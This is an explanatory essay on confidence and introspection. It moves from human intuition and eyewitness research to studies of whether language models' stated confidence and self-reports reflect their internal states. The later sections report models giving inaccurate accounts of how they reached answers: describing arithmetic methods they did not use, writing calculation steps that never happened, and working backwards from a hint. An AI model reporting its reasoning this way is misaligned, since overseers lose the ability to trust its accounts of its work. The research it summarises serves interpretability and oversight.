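Stich (2011), in *Do Different Groups Have Different Epistemic Intuitions?*, replies that Koriat's model predicts agreement only among people who draw on similar considerations. Two groups could each be very confident of opposite answers. For example, the Müller-Lyer illusion of line length strongly affects Americans but had no effect on San foragers in the Kalahari. He also thinks mindreading is universal only in the way language is. Every group has a language, but speakers of different languages disagree about which strings of words are acceptable. Children in quite different cultures come to understand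 false beliefs at about the same age, but the psychologists who found this think adults build very different ideas about the mind on that foundation.

Stich also accuses Nagel of looking for excuses only when the data go against her. Her students had also read the story from the 2001 study, and 40 per cent of the South Asians attributed knowledge in it, compared with 14 per cent of the White students. Nagel suggested that some students might have been less engaged with that story, but she had not measured engagement.

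That criticism seems fair, but later evidence has favoured Nagel on group differences. In *The Reliability of Epistemic Intuitions*, Boyd and Nagel (2013) report that two other researchers, one of whom reused all the stories about knowledge from the 2001 study, found no ethnic differences either. Boyd and Nagel add that South Asian philosophers were using stories much like Gettier's by the eighth century, and judged that the people in them lacked knowledge.

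Agreement still doesn't show that the intuition is correct, as Nagel herself says, and her appeal to everyday prediction gives it only limited support. Someone who thinks Wanda knows the time and someone who thinks she doesn't will both predict that she'll say "quarter past four" and hurry for her train. Their predictions might differ if she looked at the clock again ten minutes later, but we seldom get to make such a test in daily life. We may therefore learn from experience to judge well who has seen what, but get almost no correction on the finer distinctions in Gettier cases.

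### The feeling that one thought follows from another

People also trust steps in their own reasoning that they couldn't justify. Most people find this inference obvious without knowing any logic: "If the card is green at the top, it is red at the bottom. It is green at the top, so it is red at the bottom." Shea, in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, contrasts such steps with an example from Paul Boghossian, in which a gloomy man thinks "I'm having so much fun" and then finds himself concluding that there is so much suffering in the world. The content of the first thought leads him to the second, but the second doesn't seem to him to follow.

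Shea proposes that the gloomy man lacks a feeling of reliability. The mechanism that takes a person from one thought to the next also produces this feeling, which is strong for familiar and trouble-free patterns of reasoning and weak for others. The feeling helps determine whether she accepts the conclusion or stops to think again. She needn't understand why the pattern works, or even have the concept of reliability. Shea leaves open whether the feeling is part of what makes a series of thoughts an inference, but he thinks it helps explain how a person draws a conclusion instead of merely having one occur to her.

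The feeling would give people something between blind habit and conscious checking. In Shea's account, experience adjusts this feeling, so a pattern of reasoning feels less reliable after it has led to contradictions or failed predictions, or when other people don't accept its conclusions. For example, philosophy students may start out assuming that whenever some things share a property, there is a set containing all and only those things. The assumption seems harmless, but they grow wary of it once they learn that it can produce contradictions.

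Shea's proposal is still a hypothesis. Most of the experiments he cites measure how right a conclusion feels, and that feeling depends heavily on how easily the answer came. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people feel that the ball must cost 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. If the feeling of reliability depends partly on other people's reactions, it may also sometimes reflect agreement more than truth, as confidence did in Koriat's experiments.

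### What kind of experience makes confidence trustworthy?

In his 1998 book *Sources of Power*, the psychologist Gary Klein describes a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what looked like a simple kitchen fire. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. Moments later, the floor they had been standing on collapsed, because the main fire was in a basement he didn't know about. He attributed his decision to a sixth sense. Klein learned by questioning him that the living room had been hotter than he expected for such a small fire, and that the fire had been strangely quiet.

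Like Norman, the lieutenant had no idea where his feeling came from, but he had years of experience with burning buildings. Klein admired such intuitions, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting mistakes that people made with confidence. In their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn those cues. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy.

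Kahneman and Klein thought that firefighters and experienced nurses could meet these conditions, but that people who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts generally couldn't, however long they had been doing it. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman compares anaesthetists, who usually see the effects of their actions quickly, with radiologists, who may seldom learn whether their diagnoses were right.

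Anyone can apply these conditions without knowing how the expert reaches a judgment. The woman in the station easily meets them, since faces change slowly and people soon correct her if she greets the wrong person. Norman's power may respond to something regular in the world, but he has never had feedback on it.

Meeting the conditions makes skill possible but doesn't guarantee it, and people may think a skill covers more than it does. People are very good at recognising faces they know well but much worse at recognising a stranger they have seen only once. They also get little practice at picking strangers out of police lineups, and seldom find out whether they chose correctly. So we might expect an eyewitness's confidence to be a very poor guide to accuracy.

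### An eyewitness's first answer

Many psychologists used to think that an eyewitness's confidence was a poor guide to her accuracy. In their 2017 review *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, John Wixted and Gary Wells argued that confidence is very informative the first time the police test a witness's memory, if they run the lineup properly. The lineup should contain only one suspect, among people the police know to be innocent, and the suspect shouldn't stand out. The officer in charge shouldn't know which person is the suspect, and should warn the witness that the culprit may not be there. The witness should say how sure she is as soon as she has chosen.

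In experiments with staged or filmed crimes that met these conditions, about 97 per cent of the suspects whom witnesses identified with high confidence were guilty. Those identified with low confidence were innocent much more often. So a person's confidence can be a good guide even at a task she has never practised. Perhaps a strong match between a face and her memory feels different from a weak one, and a lifetime of recognising people has taught her roughly what the difference means.

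The 97 per cent figure depends on how often lineups contain the culprit, so it doesn't apply directly to police work. In these experiments the culprit is typically present in half of the lineups. Of every 100 confident identifications of a suspect, 97 come from lineups with the culprit and 3 from lineups with an innocent suspect. If the police were less careful about whom they suspected, and only one lineup in ten contained the culprit, there would be nine innocent suspects for every guilty one, and so 27 mistaken identifications for every 97 correct ones. Accuracy would fall to 97/124, or 78 per cent, even though the witnesses' memories and feelings were the same.

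Other researchers have questioned whether a good lineup makes up for a poor view of the crime. Giacona, Lampinen and Anastasi examined this in *Estimator Variables Can Matter Even for High-Confidence Lineup Identifications Made Under Pristine Conditions* (2021). Estimator variables are conditions that the police can't control, such as distance and lighting. If witnesses fully allowed for a bad view, those who had one would be confident less often, but when they were confident, they would be right as often as confident witnesses who had a good view. The experiment suggests that witnesses don't always allow enough for a bad view.

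Confidence can also change after the lineup. In 1998, Wells and Amy Bradfield showed 352 people a security video of a gunman, followed by a set of photographs that didn't include him. All of them picked someone, so all were wrong. The experimenter told some of them, "Good, you identified the actual suspect." These people later recalled more certainty at the time of their choice, and a better view of the gunman, than people who had been told nothing. The effect was as strong in people who denied that the remark had influenced them as in those who admitted it.

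A 2006 meta-analysis by Douglass and Steblay, covering more than 2,400 people, found that such remarks raised reported certainty by about 0.79 standard deviations. If certainty follows a bell curve, the average witness who hears one will report more certainty than nearly four in five of those who don't. Asking a witness how confident she is before anyone comments reduces the problem and leaves a record to compare with what she says in court.

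It is less clear how often this has led to wrongful convictions. For his 2011 book *Convicting the Innocent*, the law professor Brandon Garrett read the trial records of people whom DNA tests later cleared. In 92 of 161 cases with mistaken eyewitnesses, he found testimony that a witness had not been certain at first. Some psychologists concluded that the courts could have avoided many of these convictions by heeding the witnesses' initial doubts. In *Convicting with Confidence?*, Berkowitz, Garrett, Fenn and Loftus replied that nobody knows how confident many of these witnesses were at first, and warned against treating initial confidence as more important than all the other evidence.

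Wixted, Wells, Loftus and Garrett nevertheless agreed in a 2021 paper that the police should test a witness's memory of a suspect only once. Seeing a man in one lineup makes his face more familiar in the next. The witness can't feel how much of the familiarity comes from the crime and how much from the first lineup.

### What can someone check without seeing the process?

A person can start by keeping a record of how often she is right. She should write down each judgment and how sure she is before she learns the answer, since feedback may change her memory of how sure she was. She also needs a fair number of judgments. Even if she is right 20 times in a row, her true error rate could be about 14 per cent, because someone with that rate has a 5 per cent chance of making no mistakes in 20 judgments. Her record with old friends is also weak evidence of how well she recognises strangers.

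She can also look for evidence that wouldn't go wrong in the same way as her judgment. Asking herself again tomorrow is a weak test, because she will probably draw on the same considerations, and asking a friend with similar ideas may not be much better. A ruler is a good test of which line is longer, and DNA can test an identification without relying on anyone's memory for faces. If Norman compared fifty of his sudden beliefs with the news and found them all correct, he would have good reason to trust the next one, even though he still wouldn't know how he came to have them.

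Finally, she can ask whether she would have the same feeling if her judgment were wrong. A witness who saw the suspect's photograph online before the lineup would probably find him familiar even if he was innocent, so the familiarity is weak evidence that he committed the crime. The feeling may persist even after she learns this. Nagel notes that trained physicists still experience illusions about motion that contradict the physics they know. The witness can give the feeling less weight, but she may overcorrect, as people did when they noticed the preview of a word in a memory test.

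## Does a language model's stated confidence reflect an internal signal of what it knows?

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers called activations. Dozens of layers update these numbers in turn, using information from earlier tokens. The model then uses the final activations to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Everything a model writes about itself is produced this way, including statements such as "I'm 90 per cent sure". That statement might depend on activations that distinguish right answers from wrong ones, or it might just be what people tend to write in that context.

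Researchers can measure all of a model's activations, which they can't do with a brain, and can change them to see what happens. Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Canberra". We can measure its confidence in that answer in three ways.

| Measure | How researchers get it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | Read the probabilities from which the software picked the token | 0.70 for "Canberra", 0.25 for "Sydney" |
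| Internal signal | Find a pattern in the activations that goes with right answers, or with high confidence | The pattern is strong just after "Canberra" |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model | "90 per cent" |

These measures can disagree, as the probability and the stated confidence do here. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, points out that a model has no direct access to the probabilities while it is choosing a token, because they come from the output of its last layer. But earlier activations may carry similar information. Research on the subject goes back at least to 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues found that the probabilities Anthropic's models gave to multiple-choice answers were fairly well calibrated.

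Finding a pattern in the activations doesn't show that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers strengthen or weaken the pattern while the model runs, which they call steering, and check whether the output changes.

### Familiar names

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, traced how features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku strengthen or suppress one another. Features are patterns in a model's activations that respond to something recognisable. Some of those found in Haiku represented being unable to answer a question, and they were on by default when the model was acting as a chat assistant. A famous name such as Michael Jordan activated other features that suppressed this default, and the model answered. By changing these features, the researchers could make the model respond as if it had information it lacked, or as if it lacked information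 it had.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found similar signals in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, as described in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong. In Gemma 2 2B, one pattern was active almost only for known names, such as "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another almost only for unknown ones, such as "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men".

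The chat version of Gemma 2 2B originally refused some questions about unknown names. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name pattern, the model refused almost all of them, as well as a question about a well-known player. Strengthening the known-name pattern reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it caused the model to give a made-up answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Llama.

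The patterns also affect recall. Some parts of the model retrieve facts using the activations at the name, and they used those activations less when the unknown-name pattern was strong.

A name can be common enough in the training text to switch off the refusal even if the model hasn't stored the requested fact. The model then gives a plausible answer. Anthropic's researchers found some evidence that this happened when Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy, a familiar author, with a paper he hadn't written. The Transformer Circuits Thread paper leaves open whether the mechanism reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows or just a plausible guess based on the name.

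This resembles cue familiarity in people, as when those who had seen 25 + 39 thought they already knew the answer to 25 + 46. In both cases, familiarity with part of the question takes the place of checking the answer. But a person who feels that she knows a name may search for it, find nothing and say so, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku went straight on to give a title. The comparison also applies only to the cues, since these studies measured activations and outputs, not feelings.

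Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the patterns affect what a model says about its own knowledge. They asked Gemma 2 2B yes-or-no questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?" The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Steering moved its answers in the expected direction, but only slightly. A signal that strongly affects whether a model answers may therefore have little effect on what it says when asked directly about its knowledge.

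### Acting on confidence without stating it

Models learn from a lot of text in which people describe their own minds, so a convincing self-report may be an imitation. Ackerman avoided self-reports by adapting tests for animals, which can't say how sure they are but can decline a difficult trial.

In the Delegate Game, a model either answers each question or passes it to a teammate, with the aim of getting as many right as possible as a team. The model is first shown how the teammate did on similar questions. Suppose each would get 60 of 100 questions right alone. If the model delegated at random, the team would still score about 60. If it delegated only the 40 questions it would get wrong, the team would score about 84, because the teammate would get about 24 of those right.

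Ackerman tested 17 model versions released between February 2024 and August 2025 on science and general knowledge questions. Many kept questions they had answered correctly in an earlier test, rather than passing them to a teammate, more often than ones they had got wrong. But after Ackerman allowed for visible clues to difficulty, such as topic and length, the correlation between keeping a question and having answered it correctly was never above 0.3. Where the models' answer probabilities were available, they predicted the choices better than earlier correctness did, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. This suggests the models were using something related to those probabilities. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with its teammate than the stronger of the two would have done alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

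The models also relied on poor clues. Several were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on those. Nearly 30 per cent of the clues that predicted delegation pointed the wrong way. The models seem to have followed general ideas about what makes a question difficult, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people follow general ideas when they explain their judgments.

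A low score doesn't show that a model lacks an internal signal, because the model may have one without using it. OpenAI's models tended to answer too often, especially GPT-5, which Ackerman ran without its extended reasoning. A high score could depend on clues Ackerman didn't think to control for, or on training that taught a model which subjects it is bad at.

Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, measures whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test again, with a prompt saying that its previous answer was wrong and that it should choose a different one. The prompt doesn't show the previous answer, so to succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said. Since any new wording can change an answer, Ackerman compared the results with those from a prompt saying that the earlier response had been "lost in transmission".

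Even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. Ackerman considered simpler strategies, such as choosing at random, but none explained the results for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on both multiple-choice sets. An interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, found that when GPT-4o changed its answer to a factual question, it switched to its previous second choice 73 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found more directly that models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B generally predicted their own outputs better than other models did.

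These tests don't change anything inside the model. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B as it responded to four-choice questions that it could decline to answer. When they steered the activations from a low-confidence pattern to a high-confidence one, the share of questions it declined fell from 66.5 per cent to 7 per cent.

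The effect is large, but the pattern may not represent confidence. The researchers found it by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred answering over declining with questions where that preference was weak. A pattern representing willingness to answer would also differ between the two sets of questions, and steering it would have the same effect. The researchers estimate that about two thirds of the effect came from shifts in the probabilities of the options, but those options include declining, so the estimate doesn't fully answer the objection.

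The signal also wasn't very good at picking out right answers. Gemma got 59 per cent of its answers right when steering made it answer only a third of the questions, and 54 per cent right when it answered 93 per cent of them. So the questions it had declined were only a little harder for it than the others.

In the same study, GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, like Gemma, stated their confidence in words. In all four models, stated confidence helped to predict when they would decline to answer, even after the researchers took the answer probabilities into account. But it was worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

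### Where the stated number comes from

When we ask a model how sure it is of an answer, it might work out a number then from the question and its answer, or it might have evaluated the answer before we asked. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model a trivia question followed by its own answer, then asked for its confidence.

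Gemma processes text in order, so its activations at the line break just after the answer can't depend on a request that comes later. But when the researchers steered those activations, Gemma's stated confidence went up or down. The researchers also replaced those activations with ones from another question, on which Gemma had stated low confidence. Gemma then tended to state lower confidence in the current answer, although the text of the question and answer hadn't changed. The same replacement at the next position had no such effect.

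The researchers then stopped the model from looking back at parts of the text while it produced the number. Blocking the question and answer changed the output about 10 per cent of the time, no more often than in a control condition. Blocking the line break changed it about 21 per cent of the time. So Gemma seems to store an evaluation just after the answer and retrieve it later. It must have other routes to the number, since blocking this one usually left the output unchanged. The researchers found broadly the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small 24B, a model that reasons at length before answering.

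This evaluation reflects more than the probability of the answer, which is a rough counterpart of fluency because it measures how readily the model produces those words. Six measures of probability together explained only 10 per cent of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38 per cent.

But using more information didn't make the stated confidence more accurate. AUROC, a common measure of resolution, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, and the average probability of its answers had an AUROC of 0.75. So an observer who could read the probabilities would be slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones than an observer who asked Gemma how sure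 it was. Similarly, F.E.'s brain waves were a better guide to which faces he had known than his own judgments were.

Other work from 2026 suggests why a model can contain a useful signal and still state its confidence inaccurately. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Miao and Ungar found that the signals for calibration and for stated confidence lie at right angles in the model's activations, so one can change without the other. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identified circuits that raise a model's stated confidence in wrong answers. Small models may hardly vary their stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give nearly the maximum more than 90 per cent of the time when researchers simply ask for a percentage.

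### How well does stated confidence track correctness?

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 200 four-choice questions to 15 models. They used the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105.

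The researchers also report that five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25 per cent. That doesn't necessarily mean the models were poorly calibrated, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that got 60 per cent of the questions right and always stated 60 per cent would be perfectly calibrated but would score 0.24. Flash-Lite's confidence was poor, though, because its score was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50 per cent every time.

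Some of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The better models typically stated 25 per cent confidence in their answers to these. That is sensible, but it is weak evidence of an internal signal, because anyone can tell from the question alone that the answer will be a guess.

Strong models can still be very overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a September test of question answering, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 per cent confidence on average but answered correctly about 82 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the "clean" condition and mildly overconfident in the "buried" one.

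GPT-5.6 Sol's results also show that a measure of resolution can mislead. In the buried condition, it stated at least 90 per cent confidence for 118 of 123 answers, and 96 of those were right. Only one of the other five was right. If we group its answers into the three confidence bands in the published results, gamma is 0.89, but that figure leaves out ties, which make up 84 per cent of the pairs. Counting them lowers it to 0.14. The model's lower confidence did mark answers that were likely to be wrong, but its confidence gave almost no help in telling right from wrong among the other 118.

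It may be harder to predict success on a problem that nobody has solved. For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra produce a list in August 2026 of 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50 per cent likely to settle. They removed those that were unclear, badly stated or already solved, which left 87. The model worked on these until the start of September.

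| Stated chance of success (%) | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59 | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69 | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79 | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89 | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99 | 1 | 0 |

If the model's forecasts had been well calibrated, it would have solved about 54 of the problems, but it solved nine. Its ranking was still useful (AUROC 0.71), so a mathematician could have saved effort by starting with the problems it rated highest. The exact AUROC is uncertain because there were so few successes and some of the problems called for similar proofs. Khaitan and colleagues also found that the model often mistook a plausible first step for most of a proof. Similarly, Koriat's students were sure of a string when many letters came to mind, even if some were wrong.

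The ranking doesn't show that the forecasts came from a signal about the model itself. A conjecture may look approachable to any expert because it resembles others that people have solved. Researchers could test this by having another model of similar ability rate the same 87 problems. If its ratings predicted ChatGPT's successes just as well, there would be no reason to think that ChatGPT had privileged access to what it could solve.

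## Can a language model report how it reached an answer?

The language model Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds 36 and 59 to get 95. If you ask how it did the sum, it describes the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. But Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that tracing the computation revealed two parallel paths. One estimated the sum's rough size, and the other worked out its last digit. If the estimate were 92, give or take 5, and the last digit were 5, the answer could only be 95.

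Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method of doing arithmetic. If so, its explanation resembles those that Nisbett and Wilson described in people. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and may introduce errors, but if it is roughly right here, the model answered correctly while giving a false explanation of how it reached the answer.

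The steps a model writes on the way to an answer are sometimes an accurate account of how it got there. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its activations showed it finding the square root of 64, as it had written. When it needed the cosine of a large number, which it can't easily calculate, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but researchers found no trace of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that led to the suggested answer. *Self-Interpretability* notes that written reasoning can also omit what influenced an answer.

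### What a self-report has to pass

The report about addition fails the most obvious test, accuracy. But even an accurate report may have nothing to do with the state it describes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, the type of network most language models use. The model may say so only because it was trained to. A report should therefore also depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.

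A model's report should also meet Nisbett and Wilson's standard: it should be more accurate than an outsider's guess. Suppose researchers steer a model so that it keeps bringing up volcanoes, and after a few sentences it writes that it seems to be obsessed with them. The report is accurate and depends on the steering, but anyone who had read those sentences could have said the same. Lindsey rules out such cases by requiring that the state influence the report by a route inside the model, not through text the model has already written.

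### Asking a model about grammar

Researchers can't directly check whether a speaker's judgment of a sentence matches the grammar in her head, but they can at least measure the probability a language model assigns to each sentence. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared these probabilities with 21 open models' answers about the same sentences.

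They used 1,048 pairs, each made up of a good sentence and a slightly different bad one. Some pairs came from the journal examples that Sprouse and colleagues had tested on people. A model's direct preference for the good sentence is

log P(good sentence) − log P(bad sentence),

which is positive if the model gives the good sentence the higher probability. To get its stated preference, the researchers asked questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2", with the sentences in both orders.

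The models usually favoured the good sentence on both measures, but the two measures agreed only weakly with each other. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was about 0.25:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose each measure picks the good sentence in 85 per cent of pairs. They would agree on about 74.5 per cent of pairs by chance alone. A kappa of 0.25 would mean that they agreed on about 81 per cent.

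A model's statements might still reveal more about its own probabilities than about those of other models. Song and colleagues tested this by comparing each model's stated preferences with the direct preferences of every model, including near-identical twins that differed only in the random numbers with which their training began. If a model's statements simply copied its own preferences, they would match those preferences perfectly, but they would match its twin's only as well as the twins' preferences matched each other. The researchers found no evidence that a model's statements matched its own preferences better than its twin's. They got the same result when they asked the models which of two words better continued a text.

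So the models' statements about grammar seem to draw on knowledge that similar models share. But the questions were about English, not about the models' own probabilities. A person who remembers a rule from school can answer such a question without consulting her intuition. The experiment shows that asking a model about a sentence is a poor substitute for measuring its probabilities. It doesn't show that a model couldn't learn to report them with training.

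### Predicting what it would say

Binder and colleagues trained models to report on themselves and found some evidence of privileged access. They asked a model about the answer it would give to a hypothetical prompt, such as what its second character would be. They also trained another model on the first one's behaviour, but the first model still predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

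Song and colleagues object that the two models may have differed in ways that made one hard for the other to predict, even if neither could introspect. A nearly identical model would have been a stricter comparison. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews this work, describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

Even if the advantage is real, the model may have access only to its answer, and not to how it reached it. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that a model asked for the second character of its answer could work out the answer internally and then pick out that character. Similarly, you can find the last word in the first line of a song by singing the line silently. This gives you private evidence about what you would sing, but you learn nothing about how your memory supplies the words.

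### Reporting reasons that researchers put there

To check a model's report about its reasons, researchers have to know what the reasons were. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues supplied the reasons themselves. They invented preferences for 100 characters, such as Macbeth, who was looking for a flat, and Thor, who wanted a refrigerator. Each character weighed five attributes, and the weights were random numbers between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

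The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. Afterwards, the models chose between new options on each character's behalf, and the researchers estimated the weights behind those choices, much as Morris and colleagues did with people. The models reported the weights they were using in separate conversations, so they couldn't look back at their choices and infer the weights from them.

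| Correlation of reported weights with those estimated from choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without this training | .10 | −.01 |
| After training on the choices | .54 | .50 |
| After further training on correct reports | .74 | .75 |

The last row is for characters whose weights the models had never seen in a correct report, so the models had not just memorised the answers. The original models' guesses show that general knowledge about what people want in a flat wouldn't have helped much either.

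But the original models are a weak stand-in for outside observers because, unlike the observers in the human study, they hadn't seen the choices. A separate model that had studied the same 50 choices might describe Macbeth's tastes just as well. Plunkett and colleagues also accept that training the models to choose by certain weights may, as a side effect, have disposed them to describe those weights. In that case, the reports would be right without being based on what drove the choices.

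Training on correct reports also improved reports about 100 new characters, whose tastes the models had to make up. For GPT-4o, the correlation rose from .46 to .71. Common sense may explain more of this result, because it could guide both the choices and the reports.

### Do the choice and the report share a cause?

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) studied the internals of models to answer this question. They gave the same kind of training to models from the Qwen3 family. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, learned to choose long before it learned to report. At one point, its choices followed the intended weights closely (a correlation of .82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (.25). These correlations later rose to .92 and .83, though the researchers had never trained it to report anything.

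Smaller models learned to choose about as well but did not learn to report accurately. Two of them tended to report the reverse of what they did, and the researchers can't explain why.

In the large model, the learned preferences seemed to have moved to earlier layers by the time its reports became accurate. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that this shift made the preferences available to the parts of the network that put things into words. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers. The model reported much more accurately than when they trained all 40.

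They then compared 32 models that reported accurately with 32 that didn't. For each model, they estimated how much every trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, and scored how similar the two patterns were. A score of 1 means the same components matter in the same proportions for both tasks, and 0 means the patterns are unrelated. The accurate models averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. When the researchers switched on only the components that mattered most for one task, accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer components than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the effect on the other task.

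This is good evidence that a report and a choice can have a common cause, which a correlation between them can't establish. The scores can't serve as a lie detector, because those of the two groups overlapped. A model with a low score might still report accurately in some other way, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model could be a "correct confabulator".

If a model's report and its choice share a cause, the model has something like access to the grounds of the choice. It can report, for example, that ceiling height counted heavily against a flat. Nothing in these experiments suggests that it could report which layers compared the ceilings or how they did it.

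### Injecting a thought

Another way to test dependence is to change a model's state just before asking about it. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, calls his method concept injection. To get a pattern for capital letters, he recorded a model's activations as it read text in capitals and subtracted its activations as it read ordinary text. He then added the pattern to the activations while the model was doing something else:

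new activations = old activations + strength × pattern.

The researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" and asked whether it noticed one. When they injected the capitals pattern, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed to be about loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred this. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time.

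Lindsey asked whether the model noticed anything because asking what it was thinking about would have been a poor test. Suppose researchers inject a pattern that makes a model likely to write "love". The model might begin its answer with "I am thinking about", as people do, and then add "love" because the injection makes that word likely. It could do this without having registered a thought about love before the word appeared. Answering "yes" to a question about unusual thoughts requires more than writing the injected word.

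He also ran an experiment that resembles the trick with swapped photographs. He put an unsuitable word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and then asked whether the word was intended. The model normally answered that it was an accident. But if he injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model answered that it was intended. This suggests that the model used its earlier activations to judge whether the word was its own.

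Lindsey stresses that the models usually fail and that the experiments put them in an unnatural situation. He could check only that the model had noticed a thought and what the thought was about. When Opus 4.1 added that the thought was "overly intense", it may have made up a plausible detail.

### Apples

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 concepts and two of the largest open models. The results depended heavily on which layer they changed, so the first two rows of the table give the rates for the best layer.

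| | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| Reported an injection when there was none | 0 of 30 trials | 0 of 50 trials |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The detection rates leave out garbled answers, which strong injections often caused. There were also so few trials without an injection that Qwen's true false-alarm rate could be nearly 10 per cent.

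When the models guessed wrong, they named common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the researchers had injected. Qwen gives one of these words, "apple", a probability of 97 per cent when asked to name a word. If a model detected an injection by registering its content, we might instead expect its wrong guesses to be related to the right answer, such as "lake" for "oceans".

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. They think the models sometimes name the right concept because the injection also makes them likely to write that word. Two further experiments support this. When the injection stopped before Qwen began its answer, Qwen still reported an injection about as often, but it named the right concept much less often if the injection was at later layers. Right guesses also came later in the answer than wrong ones,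 perhaps because the injection takes time to override the model's default guess. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people may sense that something has changed and then make up an explanation.

Even when the models denied noticing anything, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than they did without an injection. Later layers then suppressed this effect. Like F.E.'s brain waves when he looked at his relatives, the activations showed a response that was missing from the verbal answer.

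### Would an injected model say yes to anything?

An injection might simply make a model more likely to say "yes", which would look like detection. Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of this when they asked plain questions whose answer was obviously no. They then asked stranger questions that sounded more like the original one. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself, so its reports at those layers are poor evidence of introspection.

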